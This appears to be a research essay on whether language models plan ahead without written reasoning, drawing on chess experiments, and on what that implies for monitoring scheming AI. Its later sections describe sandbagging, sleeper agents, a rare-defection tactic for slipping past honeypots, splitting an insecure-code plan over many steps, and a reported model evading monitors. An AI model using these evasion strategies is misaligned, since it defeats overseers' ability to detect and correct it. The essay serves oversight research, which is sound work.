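Acher thought that GPT-4 played worse than an older model mainly because it had been tuned for chat. But text-davinci-003, a completion model like the older one, could hardly finish a game, so the absence of chat tuning is not enough for a model to play well.

The training data probably matters too. Willison (2024) cites an OpenAI paper reporting that GPT-4's pretraining data included PGN chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. He thinks this explains why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by November 2024. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from a similar collection, a rating of about 1750 is roughly what imitation would produce. But GPT-4 was trained on such games and still played several hundred rating points worse in Acher's tests.

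According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), the blogger Dynomight tested a range of models against Stockfish on its lower settings, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. In a follow-up that Willison describes, Dynomight got chat models to play much better by changing the prompt. Giving the model three examples of a position and a valid reply helped a great deal, as did having it repeat all the moves of the game before adding its own.

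These results suggest that chat models can play better chess than they do in an ordinary chat, and that a poor result in one prompt format is weak evidence of what a model can do. Having the model repeat the moves before it answers complicates the study of latent planning. The repetition gives the model many more forward passes before it has to choose, and it places a complete game record directly before the answer. Yet the repeated text contains no future moves, so it is not written reasoning in the usual sense.

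### Keeping track of the board

A PGN record lists a game's moves but not the resulting positions, so the model has to work out where the pieces currently are to write a legal move.

Small networks trained only on game records can learn to represent the current board. Li and colleagues found such a representation in Othello-GPT, a network they trained on sequences of Othello moves, and Nanda and colleagues studied it further. In 2024, Karvonen found internal board states in a network trained on chess games. Like the internal maps of maze networks, these board states represent only the present, so a model that has one may still pick its moves by heuristics rather than by planning ahead.

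Networks can also use shortcuts to track the board. The blogger Prince describes an eight-layer transformer trained one character at a time on about 16 million chess games in PGN, a notation that marks every check with a "+". When researchers deleted the "+" from positions with a check, almost none of the features that normally detect check became active, and the network's chance of predicting an illegal move rose to nearly 40%. The network had learned to detect check from the symbol instead of working it out from the positions of the pieces.

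Carlini argues that playing legally requires some foresight, because a player may not make a move that exposes their own king, so the model has to consider what the opponent could capture next. This takes at most one ply of look-ahead, and a model can avoid it by recognising pins, where a piece stands between its own king and an attacker. Pins caused three of the eight ordinary mistakes that Acher found. In another three, a piece jumped over one that was blocking its path.

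Notation also causes errors. PGN writes kingside castling as "O-O" and queenside castling as "O-O-O". When one of Carlini's colleagues castled kingside, the model continued the text with "-O", which changed the colleague's move to queenside castling. One remedy is to give the model the whole position, for example in FEN, a one-line code for where every piece stands. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could illegal moves be explicitly prohibited in the prompt* suggests that training data may contain too few board diagrams and FEN codes for a model to have learned to use them reliably, whereas game records are common but make the position hard to track.

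### The same position with a different history

In chess, the best move depends almost entirely on the current position. A model that calculates from the position should therefore play equally well whatever moves led to it, while a model that recalls typical games should play better when the moves so far are typical.

Carlini tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on Lichess puzzles. He gave the model each puzzle twice, first with the moves of the game it came from and then with legal but absurd moves that reached the same position. In his example of the absurd moves, a player gives away the queen to a pawn. The model solved about half as many puzzles when given the absurd moves.

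He offers two explanations. The model may have inferred that the players were weak and predicted weak moves, or the strange record may have made its internal representation of the position less accurate. A third possibility is that its training data included some of the original games, which Lichess publishes. The first explanation is compatible with look-ahead, because a model could find the best move and still predict that weak players would miss it. Researchers could test the second by giving both records to an open model and comparing how accurately a probe recovers the board position from each.

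The first explanation gets some support from the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king on the second move. The model replied by moving its own king, which is one of the worst replies but a common one among people who play the Bongcloud. The model's goal, if it has one, is to continue the game record plausibly. Bad moves from such a model are therefore weak evidence that it cannot see ahead, much as Leela's mistakes were.

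Acher tried something similar by starting games with ten random moves, which takes the model well away from known openings. The model made an illegal move in only 2 of 73 games, which shows that it can still track the board in unfamiliar positions. But the random moves usually gave one side a clear advantage, so Acher concluded that a rating from these games would be meaningless. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model also plays well in such positions.

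### Forbidding written reasoning

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games, using four modes of play. Bullet is the only mode that rules out written reasoning, and the program rejects any answer that contains it. In Blitz, the model may reason before moving, and Standard is for models trained to reason at length. In these three modes, the model receives the position in FEN and the last ten moves. In Blindfold, it receives the moves as a conversation and has to reconstruct the board.

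The table compares Bullet with Blitz for three models whose prompts listed the legal moves. The last two columns give the share of 1,000 test positions in which the model chose one of Stockfish's top three moves.

| Model | Rating, Bullet | Rating, Blitz | Top-three moves, Bullet | Top-three moves, Blitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1583 | 1686 | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1382 | 1553 | 18.8% | 18.5% |
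| Qwen3-235B | 1369 | 1483 | 17.8% | 24.9% |

In ChessArena, a player that picked legal moves at random was rated 1524 and chose a top-three move 14.8% of the time. GPT-4.1 in Bullet mode was rated 1583, so the Elo formula implies that it would score only about 58% against the random player. These ratings apply only within ChessArena. Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human amateurs, is rated 2220 there but about 1600 on Lichess. So GPT-4.1 is not close in strength to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, whose rating of 1750 is on a different scale.

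Liu and colleagues conclude that banning written reasoning severely impairs the models' play. The ratings also suggest this, since chance could explain any one of the three gaps but is less likely to explain all of them. The evidence from individual moves is more mixed. Qwen3-235B chose better moves when it could reason, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 chose equally good moves in both modes. These two may often have skipped reasoning in Blitz, where it is optional. Some of their extra losses in Bullet may also have come from answers that the program rejected. Several models ranked below the random player mainly because they forfeited games through invalid answers, which the random player never gives.

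### With and without a list of legal moves

When GPT-4.1 had no list of legal moves in Bullet mode, its share of legal moves fell from 98.7% to 74.0%. To measure the quality of the moves, Liu and colleagues compared the chance of winning after the chosen move, *Q*, with the average over all legal moves in that position, *A*:

advantage = average of (*Q* − *A*) / *A*

An illegal move has a *Q* of 0 and so counts as −100%. Without the list, GPT-4.1's advantage dropped from +20.8% to +5.7%, which looks like a large loss of judgement. But the penalty for illegal moves is known, so we can remove it. If *x* is the average advantage of the legal moves alone, then

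0.740*x* − 0.260 = 0.057

and *x* is about 43%. The same calculation for the run with the list gives about 22%. The legal moves that GPT-4.1 found for itself were better on average than the ones it took from the list.

Part of that difference may arise because the model made its illegal moves in harder positions. But its share of top-three moves across all 1,000 positions also rose without the list, from 25.0% to 28.7%. The same happened in Blitz. Perhaps the list leads the model to pick an item instead of continuing the game as it would in a record. For GPT-4.1, at least, removing the list led to more illegal moves but did not worsen the choice of move. A rating from games without a list therefore reflects both the ability to make legal moves and the ability to choose good ones, and only the second could involve foresight.

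Liu and colleagues also gave the models 1,008 Lichess puzzles, grouped by their rating on the site, and supplied the legal moves. GPT-4.1 solved 7.2% of the puzzles, compared with 0.7% for the random player. It solved 18.9% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. The reasoning model o3 solved 55.6% overall, with 97.9% in the easiest group and 1.4% in the hardest. Maia-1100 solved 74.6%. A puzzle's rating depends on how often people fail it. A puzzle can be hard because its solution is long or because its first move looks unnatural, so the scores don't measure how many plies ahead a model looks.

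General language models that score low at board games without reasoning more likely lack suitable training than enough layers. The chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained solved about 95% of its puzzles without search, so the low scores do not show a limit on what one forward pass can do.

### Models trained to reason

Comparing reasoning models with other models can exaggerate the effect of written reasoning. In *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), 44 models each played 30 games against a player that moved at random. The 15 reasoning models won an average of 45.4% of their games, and the other 29 won 0.7%. But "non-reasoning" here means only that a model has no separate space for thinking. For every move, each model held a conversation of up to ten turns in which it could ask for the board, ask for the legal moves or make a move. It could also reason in that conversation.

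Most of the failures also had little to do with chess. The non-reasoning models lost 71.9% of their games by breaking the rules of the conversation, for example by failing three times in a row to name a valid action, and only 2.8% by checkmate. GPT-4o followed the rules and could avoid losing to a random player, but it rarely won. It drew 90% of its games, and its games lasted 195 plies on average, close to the limit of 200.

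In Acher's tests, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 45 legal games against a random player, winning 44 and drawing one. These games lasted about 14 moves on average. GPT-4 also won nearly all of its legal games. Acher gave the models the record of the game, while Kolasani and colleagues withheld it and showed the board as a grid of chess symbols on request. The two studies also tested different models, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the format alone, but GPT-4o's draws are weak evidence of how well such a model can play.

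GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, played the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best on 4.1% of its turns. A random player choosing from about 30 legal moves would do so on about 3%. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its turns, where a blunder is a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. The reasoning model o4-mini, at medium effort, played the best move on 19.5% of its turns and blundered on 4.2%.

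Kolasani and colleagues also varied the notation, but only for two reasoning models at low effort. The table gives the share of points each model scored against the random player.

| What changed | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (grid of chess symbols) | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Grid of letters | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| No way to ask for legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Earlier moves supplied | 75.0% | 76.7% |

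A player that fully understood the position would do equally well in every notation. Grok 3 Mini scored nearly the same in each, but o4-mini scored over 20 points higher with FEN than with the grid of symbols. Each score comes from 30 games, so the smaller differences could be chance. Removing the option to ask for legal moves also had opposite effects on the two models. Notation can matter this much even when a model can translate the board in writing before it moves, so a test without reasoning should use more than one notation.

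### Frontier models since 2025

Reasoning models have improved since these tests. The best model that Kolasani and colleagues rated against an engine, o3 at low effort, scored 758 on a scale based on chess.com. By September 2025, Saplin had reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player.

*Chess Puzzles* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a cleaner test of calculation. It uses 100 new positions generated by a program. Each game began with six random moves by each side, so remembered openings were no help, and weakened versions of Stockfish played the rest. Epoch AI kept positions with a single best move that the player had missed, and removed those where the best move just captures an undefended piece or a more valuable one. In December 2025, the highest score by a frontier model was below 40%. Five human players each tried a sample of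 20 positions, which was somewhat harder for models than the full set. The two best players, rated 2400 and 2035, scored 75%, and the lowest score was 40%. On a new version of the test in October 2026, models scored broadly the same.

The models in that test could write up to a million tokens before answering, so their scores reflect written calculation. The same positions would be a good test of latent look-ahead with reasoning switched off, because a model could not have seen them before and the filter rules out the simplest heuristic.

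An AI chess leaderboard from April 2026 may help show how much written reasoning improves play. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists its leaders as Gemini 3 Pro, rated 1810 in "Continuation" mode, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 1869 in "Reasoning" mode. If "Continuation" means completing a game record directly, as Carlini's model did, written reasoning adds little for the strongest models. But the digest defines neither mode, and the two ratings may not be on the same scale, so this comparison is only a lead to follow up.

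### Search that the model writes out

In 2024, Schultz and colleagues trained a language model on board games, including chess, Connect Four and Hex, and used it in two kinds of search. In external search, a separate program runs a tree search and uses the language model to propose and evaluate moves. In internal search, the model itself produces a tree of possible continuations and then picks a move.

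"Internal" could easily be misunderstood here, because the model writes the search tree as text and an overseer could read all of it. The result is similar to the written A* searches in the maze experiments and is not evidence of search inside a forward pass.

### A test that recall would fail

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show what a better test would need. Here O is to move:

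```
X . .
. O .
. . X
```

In this position O has to play on an edge to avoid losing, even though a common rule of thumb is to take a corner when the centre is taken. If O takes the top right corner, X has to block the diagonal by taking the bottom left, which also threatens to complete both the left column and the bottom row. O can stop only one of them, so X wins three plies after O's decision. By symmetry, the bottom left corner loses as well.

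A correct answer would be weak evidence of planning ahead, because the trap is famous and a language model's training data probably describes it. Suppose we add a rule that three in the bottom row no longer wins. The top right corner becomes safe, since X's reply creates only one threat. The bottom left corner still loses, because X's reply threatens both the top row and the right column. A model that recalls the usual advice would reject both corners, while one that works through the consequences would reject only the bottom left.

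Even here, three plies would overstate how far ahead a player must look. A player who recognises a double threat on sight has to imagine only X's next move, one ply after the decision.

In chess, a simple search program could provide a better measure of how much lookahead a puzzle requires. The program would search to a fixed depth and count the pieces at the end of each line. A puzzle needs *n* plies if the program chooses a wrong move at every depth below *n* and the right one at *n*. Researchers could then group puzzles by *n*, score only the model's first move, and present each position with both a plausible and an absurd record of the moves leading to it. A model with good positional judgement might still solve a deep puzzle by recognising a pattern, so *n* measures only how far ahead a player who just counts pieces would need to search. But recall would be a poor explanation if accuracy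 stayed high up to some depth and then fell sharply, across several notations and under slightly changed rules.

Researchers have run parts of this test on general language models. Carlini changed the game history, Acher used positions outside known openings, and Liu and colleagues forbade reasoning and did not list the legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues changed the notation, but only for models that reason. None of them changed the rules of chess or grouped puzzles by depth. Their results show that some models can keep track of the board and choose moves better than chance without written reasoning, but heuristics could also explain this. The results do not establish that the models look ahead any particular number of plies.

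Researchers outside OpenAI cannot look inside gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to find out whether it plans ahead, because its weights are not public. Small open networks trained on chess records are more practical to study first. Jenner and colleagues patched the square of a later move in Leela. This is harder in the small networks, which have no separate position for each square, so a researcher would first have to find where the network represents the later move.

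## What the findings imply for scheming without written reasoning

A model that schemes pursues a hidden goal while appearing to comply. Suppose a developer tests a model for hacking skills and will restrict its release if it does well. A model whose goal conflicts with those restrictions could answer some questions wrongly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An overseer can read this strategy if the model works it out in its chain of thought, but if the model does so only in its activations, the overseer sees a few wrong answers and has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

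*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a model is scheming only if it conceals a goal that differs from the one its developers intended and pursues that goal through complex, multi-step plans. Because of the planning requirement, evidence about how far models can plan without writing is also evidence about whether they could scheme without writing.

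### From shallow planning to readable plans

Some researchers see the limits on latent planning as good news for oversight. The argument has three premises:

1. Seriously harmful schemes require several coordinated steps of planning.
2. Language models can work out only a few such steps in a single forward pass.
3. A model that needs more steps has to write them down, and people can understand what it writes.

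If all three are true, overseers who read a model's reasoning have a good chance of catching a seriously harmful scheme.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) says the first premise probably holds for many of the most severe risks. Its examples are a model that secretly copies its own weights to another computer and a model that sabotages its developer's work, since both involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But the paper leaves open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

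The evidence for the second premise comes mainly from the star graphs. Xu and colleagues found that no model learned to handle more than five steps in training, and none got beyond eight in any test.

Korbak and colleagues defend the third premise by pointing out that a transformer can carry a result from its last layer back to its first only as a written token, so any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through text. They expect people to be able to read that text by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their usual senses. They don't claim that this guarantees monitoring will work. A model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

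Xu and colleagues say in the main text that the limits they found lend credence to monitoring if those limits hold more broadly, but in an appendix they say their work confirms that models must write out their reasoning on complex tasks. The first claim is much better supported, since they tested only one kind of puzzle, and including easier problems in training can raise the limit.

Balesni and colleagues show where such evidence would fit in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. They split the risk into three factors:

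P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

A limit on latent planning would help with the second and third factors, because overseers could read the reasoning to check whether a model is only pretending to behave well in a test, and to stop harmful actions after release. It doesn't make the first factor small, because a model could still scheme in writing. If a model could scheme without any visible reasoning, Balesni and colleagues think monitoring it for sandbagging would be impossible with the methods available in 2024. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for methods to establish that models cannot cause catastrophes through single forward passes alone.

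### Harm that takes little new planning

Carrying out a scheme can take less reasoning than inventing it. Balesni and colleagues discuss "sleeper agents", models that other researchers fine-tuned to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions. Such a model only has to recognise the condition and do what it learned to do, and it may be incapable of devising the plan itself. Balesni and colleagues don't count this as scheming, because the strategy came from the people who trained the model, but they think a complete safety case should cover it.

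A model could learn to scheme without written reasoning even if nobody deliberately trained it to. It might at first write out a strategy such as "this looks like a test, so I should do badly", get rewarded for the result, and after enough training give the wrong answer without writing the strategy down. On the simplest graphs, Xu and colleagues' small transformer similarly learned to do in one pass what it had first learned to write out. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalizing long chains of thought might also lead a model to skip important steps in its writing.

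A good reply is that the strategy would have been readable while the model was still learning it, so developers who monitored training could have caught it. A habit is also less flexible than a plan. If the developer changes how it monitors the model, a habit that worked against the old system may fail, and the model would have to reason about the new one. This reply works better for a long campaign, such as gaining control of a company's servers, than for a single act. Korbak and colleagues expect the number of dangerous actions that require little reasoning to grow as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. For example, a model that already has permission to approve large payments doesn't need an elaborate plan to misuse it.

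### Steps in a graph and steps in a scheme

Even for schemes that require planning, it is unclear how edges in a graph correspond to steps in a strategy. In a star graph, each step is a look-up among random labels. In the sandbagging example, "a high score leads to restrictions" may be a familiar association that the model retrieves at once, as it does the capital of Texas. A strategy that would take five steps to derive from scratch might then take only one or two.

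But a strategic step can also be much harder than a look-up. To predict whether an overseer will notice a code change, a model has to account for what the overseer knows, which tools they use and how they might respond. One such prediction could use up most of the layers in a forward pass. So the graph results could underestimate or overestimate how many strategic steps a model can take.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks often contain clues that might help a model get around the limit. They argue that star graphs are the cleanest case, and that failure even there tells us something about what training can discover. That is true, but the lack of clues also makes star graphs harder in one respect, so failing on them doesn't imply failing on tasks that contain clues. They also cite studies that found limits on unwritten reasoning in other domains. Testing models directly on decisions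 that matter for scheming, with written reasoning switched off, would be more informative. Korbak and colleagues recommend tests of this kind on a variety of reasoning and agentic tasks.

The chess results also don't allow immediate conclusions about language models, according to Jenner and colleagues, who say that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. They see a connection to learned optimisation, also called mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a network that itself looks for outputs that do well by some objective. The concern is that this objective could differ from the one the developers intended. They suggest that networks like Leela could be useful for studying such risks on a small scale. Their experiments show that ordinary training can produce look-ahead, which is one ingredient of a scheme, but provide no evidence that Leela has a hidden objective.

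### A plan spread over many forward passes

The limit on planning applies to one forward pass, but a language model runs thousands of them in a long task, so no single pass has to contain the whole plan. Whatever the model writes becomes input to the next pass, whether or not anyone labels it reasoning. Suppose a coding agent has the hidden goal of leaving a program insecure. Early on, it only has to write a function that omits a check. Much later, it can find that function in its input and make another change that relies on it.

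The goal could persist without being written down, because later passes can read earlier hidden states through attention. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for "rabbit" at the line break affected words later in the line. The depth limit remains, because a later layer still can't send its result back to an earlier one. But a model that kept the same goal and looked a few steps ahead each time could make a lot of progress toward it, just as a chess player who sees only two plies ahead can win a forty-move game.

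However, all the text and actions that carry the plan are visible. An overseer who reads only the chain of thought might miss it, but one who also reads the code has a chance of finding both changes. Each step also has to look innocent, and a planner that can't look far ahead is more likely to make a move that later gives it away.

Developers can also set up honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and a model that can't reason far without writing might find them harder to recognise. Balesni and colleagues point out that a schemer might avoid a honeypot without recognising it. For example, it could act on only one good opportunity in 10,000. A test with 1,000 honeypots would then have about a 10% chance of catching it, while a million real opportunities would lead to about 100 harmful acts. This policy requires patience, or something that works like it, but very little planning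 at the moment of decision.

### Whether the limit will last

Hanna and Ameisen describe latent planning in Qwen-3 as still at an early stage. They saw little complex planning, but larger models were better at preparing for a planned word, and they recommend monitoring the ability as models grow. They also suggest why it might develop faster under newer training methods. In pretraining, teacher forcing replaces a wrong "a" with "an" before the model predicts "accountant". In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own text and has to continue from its mistakes, which may increase the pressure to plan.

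They did not test this hypothesis. Reinforcement learning could also have the opposite effect if the model can write out its reasoning, because writing is often an easier way to get the reward. Xu and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning in their experiments for this reason.

The best reply to worries about scale is that models can plan much further in writing than in their activations. A scheming model that didn't write down its plan would therefore be much less capable and might fail. This reply applies only to schemes that a model can carry out with written reasoning but not without it. If latent planning improves, models will be able to plan some of these schemes in a single forward pass, even if written planning improves faster. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become capable of more complex reasoning in their activations.

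Models also write out reasoning that they don't need. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. This propensity makes monitoring useful for easy tasks too, but training could weaken it, and a model with information about the monitoring might override it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also warns that changes to training rewards or to a model's architecture could leave developers unable to read its reasoning.

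### What OpenAI reported in 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, describes monitorability as how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the chain of thought contains. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra includes less of this information and has more control over what it writes. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag undetected and sometimes get past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

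In most of these tests, Astra was told to evade the monitors, so the results show what it can do under instruction. They don't show that it would choose to evade them, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. The instruction also supplies part of the strategy, since Astra has to carry out the evasion but doesn't have to come up with the idea. This is close to the case of a learned habit.

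OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside text that looks unrelated. It takes this as a sign that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This is essentially the argument from shallow planning, and it has the same weakness, since sandbagging may be such a task. OpenAI still aims to keep reasoning readable, but concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model's alignment besides reading its chain of thought.

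Astra's architecture may also affect the second premise. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of the model uses recurrent depth, running a block of layers several times before it writes a token. A model with 60 layers that ran 20 of them three times would have 100 layers of computation per token, and the extra 40 would produce no text. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist and a co-author of Korbak and colleagues' paper, said monitoring could become harder for reasons that don't depend on such changes. Several critics were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further.

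More computation per token doesn't automatically produce deeper plans. Xu and colleagues' small transformer learned no more steps with 32 layers than with eight. Recurrent depth raises the number of steps a model could carry out, but the model must learn to use them during training. Still, the limits Xu and colleagues measured may not apply to recurrent models.

### Looking for the plan in the activations

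If a model can scheme without writing down its reasoning, overseers will need to look inside it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest how feature circuits might help when a hidden goal doesn't lead to any one telltale word. Researchers would find a direction in activation space for a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and trace its causes backwards. Few have tried this, and transcoders for large open models are scarce. Balesni and colleagues propose building probes for scheming and testing them on models deliberately trained to scheme, but they call the idea speculative.

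A probe that detected a representation of sandbagging would face the same problem as the probes for animals in stories, because what it detects might not affect the model's behaviour. A model could represent the option of cheating and reject it. Similarly, in some of the chess puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, Leela ranked a winning sacrifice first in an intermediate layer but chose a quieter move in its final output. To find out whether a plan would determine the model's behaviour, overseers would need to intervene on the representation of that plan.
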